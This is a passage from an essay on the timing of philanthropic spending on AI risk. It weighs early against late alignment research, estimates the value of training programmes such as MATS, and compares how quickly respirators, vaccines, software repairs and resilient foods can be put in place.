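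He also said that the average gap between early and late work is less than tenfold. This could be true if a few early projects were very valuable. For example, if nine in ten early projects are each worth a twentieth of a late project and the tenth is worth three, the average early project is worth about a third of a late one. A donor who can recognise the exceptional project should fund it early. Even one who can't faces only a threefold gap, which the risk of delay could outweigh much more easily than a tenfold one.

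Even a tenfold improvement in research may not justify waiting if the hazard is high. If the deadline has a one in three chance of arriving each year, a donor who waits six years has a 9% chance of spending in time. With a 5% annual return on savings, waiting keeps 12% of the money's expected value. A tenfold improvement in research would just make up for this loss, but a fivefold improvement would not.

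The improvement Christiano describes comes from being closer to catastrophe, and waiting doesn't reliably bring a donor closer. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, a donor who has waited six years without seeing it still has as long to wait, on average, as at the start. General knowledge may have improved in the meantime, but to get the full benefit of being close, the donor has to be able to see transformative AI approaching, for instance from what the latest systems can do.

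Some of the improvement has also happened already. If the value of research was to grow tenfold at a steady percentage rate over the 25 years after Ord's 2014 essay, it tripled in the first twelve. Waiting from 2026 for the rest would multiply it by 3.3.

How much is left to gain depends on when transformative AI comes. If it comes in 2028, it will probably resemble today's systems, so researchers can already study something close to the real problem. If it comes in 2035, the core technology may be different. In his March 2026 essay, Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years earlier. He suggests that people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches that depend on the details of today's world.

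The nearsightedness argument for waiting is therefore weakest on the forecasts where the hazard is highest. Both considerations favor funding research on current systems now if a donor expects transformative AI within a few years, and holding back if they expect it in 2050. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that detailed plans using ready-made techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. It also warns that work meant for a late arrival can't always be postponed without loss.

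### What became of research from before 2022

*What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, lets us compare these arguments with experience. Its author joined OpenAI in 2021 and argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI. Other participants would dispute some of its judgements about motives, but it gives a fairly detailed account of which ideas led to which systems.

The most widely used early alignment method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments and soon applied the method to language models, which led to InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of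 a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI built directly on the early papers, so this research didn't have to be redone.

But the donor also needs to know whether someone else would have done the work. *What just happened?* argues that these papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person would have written only to make AI more capable. Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if the company had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. The history's author replies that the larger model in OpenAI's comparison had been trained that way and still lost.

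Neither position makes the research look like a great use of safety money. ChatGPT didn't depend on it if Christiano is right, and if the critic is right, it helped launch a product that drew many billions of dollars into AI and so probably brought the deadline closer. The method did make models better at following instructions, which has some value, but companies had a strong commercial reason to want that.

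Around 2018, researchers were discussing three related plans for *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, many AI systems that imitate people work together, a new system learns to imitate the group, and the process repeats. In Geoffrey Irving's *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling* uses AI assistants to help people evaluate the work of the next assistant.

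According to *What just happened?*, engineering practice departed from the theory almost immediately. Christiano's safety argument relied heavily on imitation, but the papers that followed all added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. The broader idea of using AI to help people oversee AI lasted longer. In a 2023 statement, Altman described a plan to have AI help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models. In the 2025 discussion *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one participant still listed debate among the oversight methods that need work, along with monitoring a model's written reasoning. The researchers of 2018 had identified a problem that still mattered seven years later, but they had not settled how to solve it.

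More abstract research is harder to evaluate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on *agent foundations*, which tries to build a mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent reasons and chooses. In 2015 Nate Soares described the research as a search for what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler. *What just happened?* suggests that both the institute and Christiano saw such understanding mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. Developers then built neural networks without it. Its author is now excited about using agent foundations to align those networks. This is still only a hope, but it suggests that theory can have uses its first supporters didn't plan for.

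Christiano's forecasts have held up better than his methods. He argued that developers might reach human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and that takeoff would be much slower than Yudkowsky had predicted. The history's author, who criticizes Christiano on other points, considers both forecasts vindicated. The forecasts were a form of course setting, since they gave researchers a reason to experiment on ordinary neural networks. But some people wrongly took their success as support for OpenAI's whole strategy.

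A handful of famous cases can't confirm or refute a factor of ten, because histories leave out most of the papers that nobody used. Still, the early work that has lasted best mostly described what the problem would look like, and the most widely used technique was one that companies had strong reasons to develop themselves.

### The 2026 argument over the past decade

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew EA Forum readers back to Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether people had allocated resources well since then. A poll was held on whether people should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research.

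The commenter Mjreard was reluctant to be very confident, because that would mean questioning a clear success, but saw a case for growth because the community still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand and because people have several times pulled resources out of programmes that were growing well. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth copying the School for Moral Ambition, which encouraged Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer rested largely on the view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

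None of them named a research project that had gone to waste, so the exchange is weak evidence about nearsightedness. Even evidence that growth deserved more money would not show that research deserved little, since research may also have been a good use of money. Torres Latorre's answer does show how much any verdict on the decade depends on timelines. Ord had recommended putting more emphasis on direction and growth for about ten years, then more on research into specific risks for decades. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the second period will have lasted about six years, while arrival in 2050 would leave time for both periods.

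### Which research to buy early

Funders should spend early money first on research whose results could redirect later spending, such as tests of whether a safety method keeps working as models become more capable. These projects can be small, and a negative result is useful because it stops others from building on the method.

Work on oversight methods should also come early, since people will need them before they can safely hand research to AI systems. The participant in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* who listed debate would also start early on problems that later tools are unlikely to speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy, and on problems that a few years of hard work could turn into ones AI can help with. The participant's example of the second kind is the theoretical work at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to the post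 that opened the discussion, what people learn today could be worth ten times as much later if they end up directing and judging the work of AI researchers. Christiano's estimate is also a factor of ten, but in the opposite direction, and the post has no more data to support its figure than he has for his.

Mathematical and philosophical work with many sequential steps deserves steady funding, though probably not most of the budget, because it is likely to finish too late if timelines are short. If timelines are longer, later spending can't make up for the missed years, and few companies have a reason to fund the work in the meantime. Ord thinks that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that take five or more years to pay off, including foundational research.

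When to fund research on the details of today's models depends mostly on the donor's timelines. A donor who shares Kokotajlo's forecast should fund it now, because there may be no later opportunity and today's systems are already close to the ones that matter. A donor who expects transformative AI around 2050 can leave most of it for later, apart from the experiments needed to choose a research direction. Either donor should check whether the work would improve AI products. If so, a company will probably pay for it anyway, and funding it early may bring transformative AI sooner.

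## How early spending on people and organisations multiplies later work

Ord's advice to build the field before doing most of the research depends on how much a newcomer eventually contributes. A programme first has to find the newcomer and persuade them to change careers. After training, they produce little for a while and take up a lot of a supervisor's time. Their productive years come after that, and some newcomers later train others. Because this takes time, the deadline may arrive before the training is over. If it doesn't, it still limits how many productive years follow.

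### Useful years before the deadline

Suppose training takes *L* years and the hazard is constant at *h*. A trainee's work in year *t* counts only if the deadline hasn't come by then, which has a probability of e^(−ht). Adding up these probabilities from year *L* onwards gives the expected number of useful years:

useful years = ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−ht) dt = e^(−hL) / h

The numerator is the chance that training ends before the deadline. Dividing by *h* multiplies that chance by the average time left afterwards. With two years of training and a 5% hazard, the trainee has a 90% chance of finishing in time and then has 20 years left on average, which gives about 18 useful years. At a 15% hazard, the chance is 74% and the average time left is 6.7 years, which gives about 5 useful years. If the deadline has a one in three chance of arriving each year, a hazard of 41%, the expected useful time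 is 1.1 years.

Useful years drop from 18 to 5 mainly because careers are shorter, as three quarters of trainees still finish in time. The length of training matters more at very high hazards. Cutting it from two years to one raises useful years by about a sixth at a 15% hazard, from 4.9 to 5.7, and by about half at a 41% hazard, from 1.1 to 1.6.

The formula assumes that nobody retires or leaves the field. If a share *q* of trained people leave each year, the denominator becomes h + q. With 10% leaving, the 18 years shrink to 6 and the 5 years to 3. Keeping people in the field therefore matters a lot to a donor who expects a late deadline. The formula also doesn't account for trainees who never find a job or who would have joined anyway, and it counts a beginner's year of work the same as an expert's.

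The estimate is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out mentoring. Suppose each researcher works for three years and then spends two years training one person who would not otherwise have joined. The second person becomes useful five years after the first. At a 5% hazard this adds another 14 useful years, and at 15% it adds 2.3. At 41% it adds less than two months, so a donor who expects transformative AI very soon should value trainees almost entirely for their own work.

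Mentoring makes training more valuable, but it doesn't by itself make training urgent. Under a constant hazard, a year's delay removes the same share of useful years from a trainee as from the person they later mentor. A donor with a 5% return and a 5% hazard could wait a year, train 5% more people and break even. The weak point in this argument for waiting is its assumption that the donor can train any number of people in any year.

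### The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a much more detailed calculation of this kind. Its unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, which is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means defending models against inputs designed to fool them.

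For each programme, the model adds up the research a participant would do over the next 60 years. It weights the hours by type of job, ability, topic, productivity, the chance that the person stays in AI, and how far in the future the work is. A professor's year counts as ten scientist years, and a year from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist year. The model then subtracts the research the participant would have done without the programme.

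| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Five years' funding for a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One year's funding for a scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
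| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize contest at a conference | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, one year of a scientist's work can count as 84 research years if the scientist is ten times as able as average and moves from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two factors gives 100, which the model's discounts reduce to 84.

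The social event looks 170 times as good as funding that scientist. It cost about $15 a head, and the estimate rests on the assumption that it made attendees' research very slightly more relevant to safety for years afterwards. If it changed nobody's research, the benefit is zero. The model's builders called their inputs first guesses and warned that plausible views about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. The table is therefore weak evidence that donors should fund social events, but it does show that a cheap programme needs to change only a few careers to compete with paying for research directly.

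The model's treatment of time is more useful to a donor deciding when to give. In the model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because people who join a young field early can affect how it grows. Its builders suggested that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, had started a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers. At that discount, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, which is roughly when an undergraduate entering their third year would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because better models make it easier, would value a research year today at 0.23 of one then.

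These two people disagree about the value of the student's future work by a factor of 26. This is the same dispute over early and late research, and for student programmes it can matter more than how well the programme is run. It matters less for programmes for working researchers, who can change what they do within months. In the model, the combined adjustments for productivity, participants leaving AI and delay reduced the value of student programmes by factors of 20 to 70, but reduced the value of professional programmes by a factor of only about 14.

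### What happened to the people who were trained

Donors now have some results as well as guesses. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers for about three months, had trained more than 500 people by mid-2026. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active.

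In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found about 80% still in the field. Clay judged by eye who counted as in the field, and the LinkedIn profiles cover only people who listed their fellowship there, which those who left the field may be less likely to do. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring problems, Zurek (2026) doubts that the true share across all such fellowships is much above 80% and gives several reasons it might be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

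These figures can still be used to estimate the annual departure rate in the formula. If a typical MATS graduate from before 2025 had been out of the programme for two or three years, an 80% share means that 7 to 11% left each year. That is close to the 10% rate that reduced 18 useful years to 6.

Some per-person costs are easier to find than others. MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 programme a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Anthropic's four-month fellowship provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 per fellow before any stipend. More than 35% of its past fellows went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic.

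Suppose a fellowship costs $100,000 in full, 80% of fellows stay in the field, and half of those would have got there without it. Each additional researcher then costs $250,000. Dividing that by the useful years from the basic formula gives about $14,000 a year at a 5% hazard, $51,000 at 15% and $230,000 at 41%, before the researcher's salary. On Ord's timelines, training adds only modestly to the cost of a year of research. At a 41% hazard, training could well cost more than the salary, and a donor might do better to hire people who already have the skills.

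The least certain number in this calculation is the share of people who would have reached the same position without the programme. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger résumé may only move a job from one good applicant to another, though it can also lead an organisation to hire someone it would otherwise have considered too risky.

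The same survey roughly indicates how long participants take to publish a first result. Of the 33 respondents whose latest cohort was in the programme's eighth round, 36% had published something since taking part, compared with 73% of the 30 from the seventh round. MATS was then running about two rounds a year, so most people seem to publish a first paper within about a year. Alumni chose whether to answer, and successful ones probably answered more often. Still, over 65% of fellows in Anthropic's four-month programme published work from it, which also suggests a short delay.

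The lead time to a first paper may therefore be shorter than two years, but it probably takes longer than that for someone to be able to work without supervision, because a fellow's paper often relies on a mentor's choice of question. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

### Why money can't buy a large field at once

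In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what was holding their organisations back. For technical research, the main constraint they named was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior can guide only a few juniors well, and an organisation that expands too fast overwhelms the seniors it has. Organisations without spare supervisors hire only people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from trusted people who have worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would be too damaging.

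There are many able junior researchers and few places for them. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. About 11% of the alumni in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. Clay thought this inefficient, but one reader replied that some people need six months of support to change careers while others need three. MATS places around 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, so a programme of this kind would need nearly twice as many mentors to double in size.

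Early spending on training can increase the number of people whom later money can usefully train or employ. Suppose a field has 100 mentors who each train one newcomer a year, and a quarter of the newcomers become mentors five years later. If donors fund the training from the start and no mentor leaves, the field has about 200 mentors by the eighth year. If they wait until then, it still has 100. A donor who arrives in the eighth year with ten times the money can offer higher salaries, but can't immediately give newcomers five years of experience.

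The late donor could narrow the gap by recruiting experienced people from universities and industry, but this is difficult. Zurek describes a common choice between junior candidates who care about the mission and senior ones who don't, particularly in operations. An organisation with no one to run its finances and hiring may be unable to take on researchers even when it has the budget for them.

A shortage of supervisors affects what a donor should fund today. Another hundred training places for beginners will do little if nobody can supervise the graduates. Funding research managers might do more good, since they help researchers plan and finish their work and don't need to be great researchers themselves. Programmes that bring in mid-career scientists would also help, because these scientists may be ready to supervise much sooner than students. Kidd, answering on behalf of MATS, described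 plans for a residency of one to two years, which could take some fellows closer to independence. Founders are also valuable, because a new organisation can employ people whom existing ones have no room for, provided it finds experienced staff of its own.

Expanding too fast can cause other problems. In its reply to critics of mass movement-building, MATS accepts as real concerns that programmes may train more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, and that too many naive or deferential newcomers may make the field's thinking worse. The second problem could last longer, because graduates without jobs can move to other fields, but a mistaken idea is hard to correct once many people hired into the field share it.

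AI may also be lengthening the training. According to the MATS interviews, senior engineers made much better use of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with *research taste*, the ability to pick promising questions and to scope and prioritise projects without constant guidance. If taste takes five years to acquire instead of two, the expected useful years at a 15% hazard fall from 4.9 to 3.1. Donors therefore have a reason to be more selective about whom they train, and a stronger reason to start now with the people they choose.

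Some successful movements didn't face this limit. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. New members can start giving without supervision from experienced ones. Research fields grow more slowly, although Ord also points to AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was still trying to found ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord knows both of these successes well, and failed attempts would be much harder to find.

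### Trainees who go on to make AI more capable

The skills that make someone a good alignment researcher are also useful for building stronger models, and AI companies pay well for them. A donor who trains such people may therefore bring the deadline closer.

Estimates of how often alumni move into capabilities work depend on who counts and how. In its 2024 analysis of early alumni, MATS listed three who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Clay estimated that about 30 people in the nine-fellowship dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. MATS's longer-run career data are less favourable, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

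The usual reply is that one extra person makes more difference in a small field than in a large one. Suppose 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and that progress depends only on the number of researchers. This exaggerates the harm, since computing power matters too. A trainee who spends ten years on capabilities then brings the deadline forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Across the 1,000 safety researchers, that is a loss of one researcher-year, whereas the same trainee would have contributed ten researcher-years by working on safety. On these numbers, the break-even point is ten people going into capabilities for every one who goes into safety, and a ratio of eight to one in favour of safety is far better than break-even.

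This reply works for the average trainee but is weaker for exceptional ones, because a single founder or inventor can move a field by much more than one part in 10,000. People worried about AI risk helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and if earlier field-building is blamed for those companies, the harm might outweigh everything else it did. Defenders of field-building answer that it should then also get credit for the whole movement to reduce AI risk, and that without this movement the same technology might have arrived slightly later in a much less prepared world. Either way, AI now attracts so much money and talent that a few more recruits are unlikely to speed it up as much as the early founders may have done.

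A job title can also be a poor guide to whether someone's work makes AI safer. A company's safety team may improve its products, as training on human feedback did, and someone on a pretraining team may catch a dangerous flaw. Donors can lower the risk that graduates go into capabilities work by funding programmes that publish where their alumni work, and by paying for enough safety jobs outside the companies that graduates don't have to choose between a capabilities job and no job.

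### Whether resilience fields grow in the same way

Early spending on stockpiles doesn't compound, because stored masks don't produce more masks. But resilience also needs people to design the masks, test whether a vapour is safe to breathe and find weak points in a hospital's software. They need training, and some of them will train others. The useful-years formula applies to them just as it does to alignment researchers.

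They may even stay useful for longer, because some resilience work still helps after transformative AI arrives. If a biosecurity specialist's work remains useful for three years after that date, then with two years of training and a 15% hazard, the expected useful time rises from 4.9 years to 7.7. The gain disappears if AI systems can do the specialist's job by then, or if no specialist can do anything about the danger.

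However, early money probably multiplies less in biosecurity than in alignment. Biosecurity can recruit experienced people from public health, virology and engineering, which are large professions. A donor who arrives late could hire some of them and teach them what is specific to AI-designed pathogens, which should be quicker than training a researcher from scratch. The case for early spending is strongest for the few people who understand both AI and biology, since no large profession supplies them.

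Software defence is in a similar position. Zurek notes that nearly half of the AI company jobs on one widely used job board for the field asked for information security skills, while very few programmes train people for AI security. Industry has many security engineers, so money might attract some of them quickly. But Zurek also says that AI's hacking abilities are changing what these jobs will involve, so a donor could train people for tasks that AI soon takes over.

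There is little evidence yet on how well such training works. MATS opened its first biosecurity track in autumn 2026, for technical researchers who work on advanced AI and catastrophic biological risk. The first cohort was due to finish on 4 December, so no one will know for at least a year how many of its fellows stayed in the field.

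## How quickly resilience measures can be put in place

A donor who plans to buy protection late needs every step between payment and protection to happen quickly. Most measures go through six stages: researchers find something that works, regulators test and approve it, manufacturers build the capacity to make it, someone stockpiles it, the stock reaches the people who need it, and they use it correctly. Late money speeds up some of these stages by paying for overtime, air freight and a better place in the queue. It does much less to speed up a medical trial that has to wait for people to fall ill, or a machine that takes months to build.

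Suppose a new protective device needs twelve months of research, six of testing, nine to build a production line and one for delivery. Starting from nothing takes 28 months. If someone has already paid for the research and testing, it takes ten months. If the production line also exists and is idle, it takes little more than one month, and if the devices are already in people's workplaces, there is almost no wait. Money can also make stages overlap. Building the line during testing cuts the total from 28 months to 22, but the line is wasted if the device fails.

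The lead time of a resilience measure therefore depends on what people have already paid for. Waiting is safe only where the slow stages are finished, and progress on those stages differs greatly between masks, vaccines, software and food.

### Respirators

On 21 January 2020, the manager of 3M's mask factory in Aberdeen, South Dakota, told staff to expect a jump in demand because of a new virus in China. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, the company had added assembly lines to be kept idle until an emergency, and the factory switched them on almost immediately. Within two months 3M had doubled its worldwide output of disposable N95 masks, which filter out at least 95% of airborne particles, to about 100 million a month, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *3M Doubled Production of N95 Face Masks to Fight Coronavirus*.

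The next doubling needed new machines. With help from Defense Department contracts, 3M (2020) planned to raise its US output from 35 million masks a month to more than 95 million. Worldwide, 3M expected the first new capacity in 60 to 90 days and the full doubling within a year. It finished a new US line in June and expected to reach 95 million a month in the autumn, according to the Star Tribune's *3M says it's on track with N95 production goals* (2020). 3M needed most of a year for this doubling, compared with two months for the earlier one, when it could use idle machines it had already paid for.

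Even the idle lines took time to reach full speed. Nicole McCullough of 3M told a workshop that neither the company nor its suppliers kept large inventories, so 3M first had to order far more raw material and hire workers (National Academies, *PPE/PPT Supply Chain and Standards During COVID-19*, 2023).

More disposable masks would still have left most workers without one. The United States has about 50 million essential workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If each used one mask a day, 95 million masks would last less than two days, and the 540 million N95s in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted about 11. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), from ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on food and infrastructure in disasters, also concludes that stockpiles and the world's factories probably couldn't equip vital workers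 in an extreme pandemic.

Reusable respirators largely avoid this problem because one mask can last a worker through the whole emergency. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports a recommendation to stockpile 58 million of them, enough for US essential workers for 150 days. At $20 to $50 each, they would cost $1.2 to $2.9 billion. It proposes starting with 200,000 for frontline hospital workers for about $10 million, which a single large donor could afford.

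A donor who wants a government to buy the rest has to persuade it first, which may be the slowest stage. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* outlines a campaign of two to three years to win a commitment from one country. Several people at the meeting that Walker and colleagues describe said the discussion had already gone on for more than two decades.

*The Four Pillars* aims for most critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours. Factories can't make and deliver masks that quickly, so the masks must already be stored in or near workplaces. They also need to fit. In 2020 the US stockpile distributed its masks by population, and some places may have received models that their staff had never been fitted for. US employers must normally arrange steps such as medical evaluations before handing out reusable respirators. Regulators could announce now in what circumstances they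 would relax that rule, which would cost very little and avoid a delay in an emergency.

Shelf life is the best argument for buying masks late. The facepiece often lasts ten years but the filters only five, so maintaining a stock costs about $3 per worker a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation cites a 4 to 11% chance of another pandemic in the next 20 years, or 0.2 to 0.6% a year. At those odds, a mask would have to save $500 to $1,500 in a pandemic to cover its cost. The Federation estimates that an infected employee can cost $340 a day, so preventing five days of illness per worker would be enough, even without counting lives saved. This suggests that a stock is worth holding even if AI never makes pandemics more likely.

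### Vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The first trial volunteer had received a candidate vaccine by mid-March. Researchers spent most of the remaining time testing whether the vaccines were safe and worked.

Until then, the fastest development and approval of any vaccine had taken four years. GloPID-R, a network of research funders, credits the improvement to earlier research on other coronaviruses and to new technology. Covid therefore wasn't a case of starting from nothing. The 326 days show how quickly vaccines can arrive when someone has already paid for years of relevant research and governments are willing to spend almost anything on the rest. During that time the world recorded 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, according to Joi (2022),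 in *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, or CEPI, wants to cut this to 100 days. By day 100 of Covid, only about 200,000 people had died, as CEPI's Saville points out in Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022). The plan depends on doing as much as possible before anyone knows which pathogen will cause the next pandemic. CEPI's five-year strategy, of which the mission is the central part, has a budget of $3.5 billion, according to CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022)

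CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* counts from when somebody recognises the threat to when a vaccine is ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale. The disease may already have been spreading for weeks by the first day, and most people will still be unvaccinated when the count ends. Saville acknowledges that the benefit depends on what triggers the response and how long it takes to vaccinate a population.

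The independent International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, reported in January 2026 that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas, according to ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026). The secretariat's own announcement, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), warns that readiness is increasingly fragile. Masks can be stockpiled, but a vaccine programme's trial networks and factories need money every year, so a donor who pays for three years and then stops may leave little behind.

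An engineered pathogen could spread too fast even for a vaccine that met the 100-day target. *The Four Pillars* considers one whose infections double every three days. If monitoring detects it when 0.1% of people have caught it, nine more doublings, which take 27 days, would infect half the world. By then, 3M's idle lines would still be speeding up, and a 100-day vaccine would be more than two months away. Only protection people already had would help in that first month, though it might keep enough of them alive and working to make the vaccine.

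### Software repair

Buying a software repair late can leave too little time to put it in place, even though copying it costs almost nothing. Someone has to find the flaw, write the repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw two months earlier, but many machines still didn't have it.

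Hospitals and utilities have good reasons to be slow to update their software. A hospital has to make sure an update won't stop a scanner from working. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and some of its equipment may be so old that nobody writes updates for it any more. Paying more during an attack wouldn't remove these obstacles quickly.

AI now speeds up finding software flaws and writing repairs. Suppose those two steps used to take 30 days and installation takes 60. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the total falls only from 90 days to 61. Attackers can use the same tools, and a published repair helps them because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Faster discovery could therefore leave an organisation that installs repairs slowly in more danger than before.

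Zaremba expects organisations with fewer resources to find it much harder to put AI defences in place as quickly as they need to, and says the OpenAI Foundation will concentrate on them. For a donor, this suggests funding the ability to install repairs now: a list of every machine, spare systems to test updates on, replacements for equipment that nobody can repair, and staff who know how the systems fit together. Much of this stays useful whichever flaw turns up, but it needs constant upkeep because organisations keep changing their systems. Paying for AI systems to find flaws and write repairs can probably wait, since the tools are improving.

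### Food without sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block much of the sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores roughly half a year of food. By one estimate, if the sun were blocked for five years, about 90% of the war's survivors would starve, assuming no aid or migration. Storing enough food to prevent this would be very expensive and take a long time, and rushing it would raise food prices and leave millions more people malnourished.

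*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers alternatives to ordinary farming. Mushrooms can grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Seaweed and simple tropical greenhouses need some sunlight, but less than ordinary farms. Companies already sell some of these products, which makes preparation cheaper. A factory that makes fish feed from natural gas might switch to human food in an emergency if engineers had already worked out how to convert it.

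Estimates of the cost of research and planning run from $10 million to $190 million. For comparison, a pilot plant for a new chemical process commonly costs $1 million to $20 million. How long the preparation stays useful is much less certain. One set of estimates averages 20 years, and another averages about 75, based on the view that plans go out of date only as fast as industry replaces its equipment.

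The study uses estimates of how much of the lasting damage preparation would prevent, not how many months it would save. It suggests that later work could look at how much sooner large-scale production would begin. A donor would find that more useful, because it is fairly clear when food stores would run out. Cutting the delay from twelve months to six would bring food at about that time, while cutting it from thirty months to twenty-four would still be far too late for most people.

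| | Time without preparation | Time with preparation | Cost of preparing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Most of a year to expand production | Two months to double output from idle lines, or within a day from stock at work | $20 to $50 per worker for stock | Ten years, but five for filters |
| Vaccines | Four years or more before Covid | 326 days for Covid, with a target of 100, plus the time to vaccinate people | $3.5 billion for CEPI's five-year plan | Needs continued funding |
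| Software repair | More than two months for many English health bodies in 2017 | Perhaps days, where staff can test and install at once | Depends on the number and age of the systems | Needs constant upkeep |
| Food without sunlight | Uncertain, with about six months of food in store | Uncertain, but has to start within about six months | $10 million to $190 million, probably an underestimate | 5 to 150 years |

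The "perhaps days" entry for software is a rough guess, and the actual time would depend heavily on the system. For the other measures, money spent during the emergency would at best shorten the last few stages.

### Small payments that make a later purchase fast

3M's idle lines are an example of readiness spending. Governments and donors can get a similar result from a *purchase option*, a contract that gives the buyer the right to a set number of masks when an emergency starts. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a "virtual" cache. Such a contract would encourage manufacturers to keep spare machines and practise using them. But some workers might be exposed before their masks arrived, particularly if the pandemic disrupted transport. An option is also useless if takeoff is too fast for anyone to exercise it.

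Spare capacity is also hard to maintain. At a National Academies workshop, Dente of the respirator maker Dentec said many companies were still paying for buildings they had needed during Covid but no longer used. Finding and training staff during the pandemic had also been difficult. Dente thought stockpiling was the best way to prepare. Congress has rescinded some of the payments that kept US factories ready to expand. A donor who buys an option should insist on regular tests, because the contract is worth little if the factory has sold its spare machines.

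Knowledge is often cheaper to keep ready than equipment. At the start of Covid, the US stockpile held masks that were about ten years old, many of them past their expiry date. A three-year government study of old masks was just finishing, and it showed that they still protected people, so the stockpile could send them out. Susan Gorman of the stockpile said it would have had nothing to send without them.

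*The Four Pillars* also proposes preparing mostly through knowledge, with a guidebook or AI assistant that tells people how to make a building safe from airborne pathogens. The goal is for a randomly chosen group to do it within two weeks, using household or stockpiled materials. For example, they might make air filters from home insulation and push air through them with a furnace fan. The essay suggests that $5 million to $10 million a year could achieve this by the end of 2027, if it is possible at all. Testing the method early is worthwhile because millions of people can have the instructions at once if it works, and there is still time to buy something else if it doesn't.

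Readiness payments usually cost less than a full stock, but they may not be enough. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading the government's purchases of respirators over the respirators' shelf life, which would give manufacturers steady orders. If respirators last ten years, the government would buy a tenth of the stock each year. This is sensible if the danger is equally likely in any of the next 30 years. But half the workers would still have no mask after five years, so anyone who expects AI to make engineered pandemics much easier by then should prefer to buy the whole stock now, even though it would all expire at about the same time.

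### The case for funding food resilience within a few years

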